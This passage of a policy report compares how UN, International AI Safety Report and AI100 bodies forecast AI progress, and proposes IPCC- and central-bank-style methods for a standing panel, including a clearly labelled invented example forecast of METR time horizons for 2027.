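The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the UN report, whose short-term list begins with larger models. Both could be right if models grow for another year or two and then shrink, and the UN panel also mentions shortages of energy and good data. But a government planning its electricity supply needs to know which comes first and when, and neither report gives a date. Because developers disclose so little about training compute, outsiders might not be able to settle the question even afterwards. METR tentatively found that no bottleneck would stop Anthropic within 12 months, which is some evidence against an early limit, at least for that company.

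The conclusion about surprises is honest, given how the 2021 predictions turned out. But it provides almost no information as a forecast, because nearly any outcome in 2031 would fit it.

| Statement about the future | Date | Probability or range |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel: three lists of coming capabilities | None | None |
| UN panel: agents do tasks of days or weeks | "Soon", if the trend continues | None |
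| UN panel: American productivity | 2030 | Median of a survey, and a second figure for rapid progress |
| Safety Report: OECD scenarios | 2030 | None |
| Safety Report: expert forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| AI100: shift from scaling to reasoning and smaller models | None | None |
| AI100: as many surprises as in the past five years | About 2031 | None |

#### How independent the reports are

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN report cites the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the information gap between companies and the public. Both reports rely heavily on measurements from Epoch AI and METR. If the two reports agree that AI is improving quickly, a ministry should therefore count this as little more than one opinion. AI100 had a separate panel and emphasized limits more,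 so its agreement on the speed of recent progress is somewhat stronger evidence.

### How old the evidence was

The UN panel published a doubling time of four to seven months, and less than five months later METR reported 3.6 months. METR's new figure is equivalent to growth of about ten times per year, compared with 3.3 to 8 times for the panel's range.

METR's earlier figures suggest that progress did not accelerate after the panel finished writing. Its January estimates were already about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and the November figure lies between them. An estimate of faster progress than any in the panel's range was therefore public two months before the panel first met.

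The panel took its chart of time horizons from Epoch AI. The chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months that shortens to 4.6 months after October 2024. The highest mark on its scale is four hours, which suggests that the data end around the turn of the year, before METR's much higher estimates from February and May. Other figures in the reports were much newer or much older.

| Figure | Latest data | Published | Approximate age |
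|---|---|---|---|
| UN report: benchmark scores | April or May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1–3 months |
| UN report: time horizons | Around the end of 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 6 months |
| UN report: national shares of computing power | May 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 13 months |
| Safety Report: evidence in general | Before December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | At least 2 months |
| AI100: employment of young workers | June 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 5 months |

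The UN panel included benchmark scores that were only weeks old, so slow drafting alone cannot explain why the figures for time horizons and computing shares were so much older. The choice of source must have mattered too. Similarly, the UN report's employment figure of roughly 15% for young American workers came from a 2025 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, while AI100 used the same lab's estimate for June 2026, which was 19%.

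The UN panel handled old evidence well in one case. It cites a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks, and it tells readers to treat the result as a floor because models had improved since. With a similar note beside the doubling time, a cyber-defence agency would have known whether the figure was likely to be too high or too low.

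## What a standing panel could add to forecasting

None of the expert groups that advise governments on AI publishes its own capability forecasts with dates and probabilities, although some of the people who first called for such a group wanted it to do so. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) outlined a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The proposed panel would agree on common indicators and estimate when AI would reach technological milestones. The essay *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* also calls for evidence-based predictions. Two of the proposers, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time, and the proposal protects companies' intellectual property. This protection could favour the companies,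 but they are unlikely to share data without it.

Many institutions have taken the IPCC as their template, including the international biodiversity panel and a planned body on chemicals and waste (Hughes, 2025, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*). *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people often compare the UN's AI panel to the IPCC. But Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, warn that later bodies have not gained the same traction. An AI panel may gain more from borrowing particular methods, some of them from economics, than from copying the whole institution.

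### Six possible functions

#### Comparable indicators

A standing panel could choose about eight indicators, such as chip sales, time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the delay before open-weight models catch up. It would fix their definitions and join the old and new series whenever a tester replaced a benchmark. Statistical offices can do the same when a product disappears from the shops, by pricing the old product and its replacement in the same month and joining the two series at that point. This keeps the inflation rate comparable over decades. Whittlestone and Clark name inflation as an example of a metric that governments rely on, and suggest convening experts to find a consensus measure where AI researchers use many competing ones.

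Joining an old measure to a new one works well only if the two differ by a constant factor. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimate fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-5, so multiplying every old figure by the same number would have distorted the trend. The panel would need someone to run old models on the new tasks, which costs money and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model.

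#### Calibrated language

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
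| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding separately from its probability, on five levels from very low to very high. Confidence depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Heads on a fair coin toss and an outcome of a poorly understood technology might both get a probability of 50%, but only the estimate for the coin would merit high confidence. Under the guidance, authors also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is.

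Mastrandrea and colleagues say each finding needs a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind it. They also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. Under such rules, the UN panel's statement that AI agents will "soon" do tasks that take days or weeks would have needed a date and a probability.

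Readers can still misunderstand the standard terms. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, participants took both "unlikely" and "a small probability" to mean between 15% and 20%. But 53% thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". In a later experiment, people inferred more scientific consensus from a numerical range of 10–33% than from "unlikely". The participants were members of the British public, and officials may read such terms differently, but a panel could easily print the number beside the word.

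#### Comparing models on common assumptions

In one standard climate experiment, every model starts with the same atmosphere, and carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, doubling after about 70 years. Researchers then compare how much warming each model simulates. Since the input is identical, the differences in warming come from the models.

*The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024) describes how model intercomparison began with roughly ten modelling groups, whose results fed into the IPCC's first report. The early experiments documented systematic errors and looked for their causes before anyone judged how well the models performed. Researchers in other fields have adopted the method. *The Glacier Model Intercomparison Project (GlacierMIP)* (2026) requires every glacier model to run with the same 28 combinations of climate model and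 emissions path.

An AI panel could run each timeline model with the same growth in compute, starting level of automation and definition of the milestone. If one model then gave 2029 and another 2040, their builders could trace the gap to a particular assumption, such as how quickly new research ideas become harder to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommends similar stress tests by institutions independent of the AI companies.

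Agreement between forecasting models is weak evidence if the models share parts. Thomas Kwa's timeline model, for example, is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Climate scientists have also found it hard to decide which models to trust. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* explains that the IPCC's latest assessment rated models on how well they reproduced past temperatures and used the best ones to project warming. *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill* shows that such ratings can mislead when researchers project other quantities, such as rainfall. AI modellers have almost no past data for such ratings. Comparing AI forecasting models would therefore show why their dates differ, but not which date to believe.

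#### Forecasts that someone scores

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official forecasts for the government's budget, must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The US Congressional Budget Office compares its forecasting record with those of the White House and private forecasters. After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods, and he recommended using alternative scenarios more.

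Such reviews are most useful when they separate the causes of an error. If a panel's forecast for time horizons turned out too high, developers might have bought fewer chips than expected, or each chip might have contributed less than expected. The panel would need a better forecast of investment in the first case and a better model of AI progress in the second.

A budget office forecasts the same quantities for decades, so its errors eventually show a pattern. An AI panel that made five forecasts a year would have only 15 after three years, many of them dependent on the same trend. That is too few to measure the panel's skill precisely, though it might be enough to reveal a strong tendency to underestimate or overestimate the pace of progress.

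#### A route to confidential data

US airlines share safety data through a programme in which MITRE, a non-profit, combines their records. Participants can see hazards across the industry without seeing a competitor's records. Pouget and colleagues suggest similar trusted intermediaries for AI, which would collect test results and deployment figures, then remove sensitive details. To encourage companies to take part, governments could use reporting requirements or "safe harbour" rules, which protect a company from penalties for what it discloses.

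The UN panel would have difficulty playing this role. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly at big American technology companies. A developer would hesitate to give research data to a group that includes its competitors' employees. A small separate staff could examine the data instead, but then the panel could not publish a full traceable account. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had the same weakness.

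The panel could partly solve this by publishing two forecasts, one based on public evidence and one that also uses the confidential data. If the two were close, governments would know that the confidential data changed little. A large gap would give them a reason to seek access to the data themselves.

#### Updates when an indicator crosses a set level

If British inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why and saying what the Bank will do. Because the threshold is set in advance, officials can't delay responding by arguing about whether the change matters.

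The RAND report suggests two such levels for AI: when AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, and when it automates more than half of AI research. Suppose a panel set a level of 80 hours, or two working weeks, for the 50% time horizon. From METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours, models would reach that level in May 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in October 2027 if it doubled every seven. In the slower case, the UN panel's May report would come out five months too early to cover the event.

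Time horizons are much less precise than inflation figures, so a false alarm is a real risk. A panel would do better to publish a short update when the central estimate crosses the level, and leave costly measures until further tests confirm the crossing. Waiting for the lower end of the interval to cross would delay the update by more than four months at the faster growth rate, if the interval were as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

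### Disagreements about the design

#### Speed and consensus

According to Pouget and colleagues, representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes an IPCC meeting that ended more than 30 hours late without agreement on when the next reports would come out.

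The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a faster design. Working groups would report twice a year, and an expert committee would use their work to write an annual report. An advisory council could record dissent in footnotes, change the text by a two-thirds vote, and approve the report by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. Voting may work for wording, but it is a poor way to set a forecast because delegates could bargain over the median. A panel could instead publish the spread of its members' individual estimates, which requires no agreement.

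Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the experts behind the UN panel's first report for reaching so much agreement in so little time. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report smoothed over disagreements that the panel's mandate requires it to document. They want the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and to use calibrated language.

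The IPCC's critics disagree about which way consensus biases a report. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* cites complaints that the IPCC suffers from groupthink and is too pessimistic. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that political compromise has made its predictions too optimistic. Publishing panel members' individual estimates and scoring them later would make either bias visible.

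Oweke notes that long cycles allow experts to review drafts extensively, and that the UN panel's thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. But for a forecast that expires within a year or so, lighter review is a reasonable tradeoff for publishing on time.

#### Breadth and technical depth

Pouget and colleagues expect that a panel covering only the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on its benefits. A broader panel wins more support but works more slowly and has more to disagree about.

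Different forecasting questions can require different people. Predicting time horizons takes a few specialists who understand how testers choose tasks and fit curves. Those specialists may know very little about how quickly rural clinics in Kenya will adopt AI, and a panel with members from many countries could add much more to that forecast. The whole panel could agree on the questions, then assign each one to a different small group.

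#### Independence and government nomination

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have more influence over nominations and to give the panel some guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions are understandable, since governments are more likely to use a panel's findings if they helped to shape the panel, but they may also try to influence what it concludes.

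Tucker and colleagues argue that independence from companies needs as much attention. The UN panel named its donors but did not publish the amounts, any conditions attached or its members' financial interests. Tucker and colleagues recommend full declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that doesn't tie a donor to a particular product. Official forecasts make independence more urgent, because a member who owns shares in an AI company could profit from a forecast that raises expectations.

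#### One body or several

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports: a broad UN assessment produced over several years with close government involvement, and a yearly report on advanced AI written by independent scientists. The yearly report would handle forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise. Possible hosts were the network of government testing institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that brings scientific bodies together.

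Two reports now exist, but independent experts write the UN's every year without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had a different kind of UN report in mind, and warned that such a process could lose the political benefits of the UN without matching the technical depth of a specialised report. Having two bodies is also less useful because they overlap, especially as Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. They could still provide separate opinions if each answered the same forecasting questions before seeing the other's results.

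#### Effects on investment and competition

A forecast can change what it predicts, a problem that the RAND report calls reflexivity. If an official panel expected AI to do month-long projects by the end of 2027, investors might pay for more data centres and help make the forecast come true. A government might speed up its programme for fear of falling behind a rival. The forecast could also lead governments to restrict AI, which might make the forecast turn out wrong.

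Investors already hear bold forecasts from companies that need their money, so a cautious official range might calm the market as easily as excite it. A single dramatic date, such as one for the arrival of superhuman AI researchers, is more likely to excite the market than a range on a familiar indicator. A panel can reduce this risk by always publishing the whole range and by announcing release dates in advance, as statistical offices do, so that nobody can trade on early knowledge.

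The panel can also publish forecasts conditional on what governments do. The RAND report recommends these because officials cannot tell from an unconditional probability how their decisions would change the outcome.

### Where the climate analogy fails

Climate models calculate how air, water and heat move, using physical laws that scientists have tested independently of the temperature record, so researchers have grounds for projecting what will happen at levels of carbon dioxide that nobody has measured. AI forecasters have no equivalent and instead extend trends fitted to a few years of data. Those trends can change when developers find a new training method.

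Climate scientists around the world share measurements from weather stations and satellites, while the most informative data on AI research belong to a few companies. The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed papers, but Pouget and colleagues point out that much important AI research appears without peer review because the field moves so fast.

The time scales differ even more. The IPCC plans to release its next synthesis report by late 2029. In the three years from November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months and about a thousandfold if they doubled every 3.6 months. A UN committee on radiation avoids line-by-line approval and still has political standing, but Pouget and colleagues attribute this partly to the stability of radiation science.

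Economic forecasting resembles AI forecasting more closely than climate forecasting does in some ways. Budget offices and central banks cannot rely on physical laws, they work with data that statisticians later revise, and the people whose behaviour they forecast react to what they publish. Their frequent forecasts and regular reviews suit AI better than the IPCC's long cycle, but the IPCC's language for uncertainty could easily be used for AI.

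### An illustrative forecast for the end of 2027

The following statement is an invented example of what a panel could publish about time horizons. Its probabilities and dissenting members are also invented.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Question | What will be the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model released to the public by 31 December 2027? |
| Measure | METR's published central estimate for software tasks with checkable answers |
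| Median | 250 hours |
| 80% range | 80 to 800 hours |
| In words | It is likely (67%) that the horizon will exceed 170 hours, about one working month |
| Confidence | Medium, from medium evidence and medium agreement |
| Assumptions | No long halt in frontier training; compute keeps growing; new tasks remain comparable with those of November 2026 |
| Conditional forecast | Median of 90 hours if frontier training stops for six months in 2027 and no progress occurs during that time |
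| Dissent | Five of 40 members expect more than 800 hours because AI will speed up AI research; four expect less than 80 because gains from current training methods will run out |
| Publication date | 15 January 2027 |
| Scoring date | 31 March 2028, to allow time for testing |

The range starts from METR's figure of 27 hours, published 13.4 months before the end of 2027. Different doubling times that METR has reported give these results:

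| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 102 hours |
| 4.3 months | 234 hours |
| 3.6 months | 356 hours |
| 2.9 months | About 650 hours |

The illustrative range is wider than these results because the trend could change and each estimate has a large margin of error. The evidence counts as medium because the trend held when the data were reanalysed, but the evidence comes mostly from one organisation.

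The Brier score works for the yes-or-no statement about 170 hours. The range needs a different score, which rewards a narrow range but punishes a miss. For an 80% range measured in doublings, it is

*score = log₂(upper end / lower end) + 10 × (doublings by which the outcome misses the range)*

and lower is better. The factor of 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% chance of a miss. With it, forecasters get the best average score by giving the range they really believe.

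| Outcome | Range of 80–800 hours | Range of 27–2,700 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,600 hours | 13.3 | 6.6 |

A panel that gave the very wide range to be safe would never score badly in these two cases, but whenever the outcome fell within the narrower range, it would score worse than a panel that had given that range.

If METR ran out of sufficiently long tasks, it might be able to report only that the best model's horizon was above 200 hours. That would be too little to score the range properly, but enough to score the statement about 170 hours, which is a good reason to include both. A cyber-defence agency could also use the 170-hour statement directly. If it had decided to act once month-long tasks had at least a 40% chance of coming within reach, a forecast of 67% would be enough.

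### What a panel could do now

The UN panel has considerable freedom to begin this work. Oweke explains that its co-chairs and vice-chairs must write its rules of procedure because governments did not. The panel's founding resolution already allows thematic briefs, and according to the United Nations report, it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

| Function | Possible under the existing mandate | Needs new money or powers |
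|---|---|---|
| Comparable indicators | Choose existing measures and fix their definitions | Money to test old models again and to time people on new tasks |
| Calibrated language | Adopt it in the next report | Nothing significant |
| Model comparison | Publish common assumptions and invite modellers to use them | Money for modellers and coordinating staff |
| Scored forecasts | Include a few in a report or brief | Permanent staff to keep the record when members leave |
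| Confidential data | Ask companies to share data voluntarily | Laws or binding agreements, and a secure place to examine the data |
| Rapid updates | Set levels in advance and issue briefs | Staff who follow the indicators all year |

The panel's job is to summarise existing research, so a government could object that a new forecast goes beyond that job. The IPCC faces a similar limit, but its guidance allows authors to turn expert judgement into probabilities as part of an assessment. Member states could avoid the dispute by explicitly asking the panel for forecasts. The International AI Safety Report could also include forecasts, since its writers control its content.

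Better measurement would be harder to fund from voluntary donations. Timing people on a set of 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours of skilled work, which at $100 an hour would cost $2.7 million before anyone had tested a model. The EU's scientific panel has an advantage in obtaining confidential data because it has a legal route through the Commission. But the Commission would have to accept that forecasting was part of the panel's work, and the AI Act's exemption for research could still keep internal models out of reach.

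Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve until early 2029. Their next report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If it included a forecast for the end of 2027, the same members could publish the forecast's score and explain their errors before their terms end.
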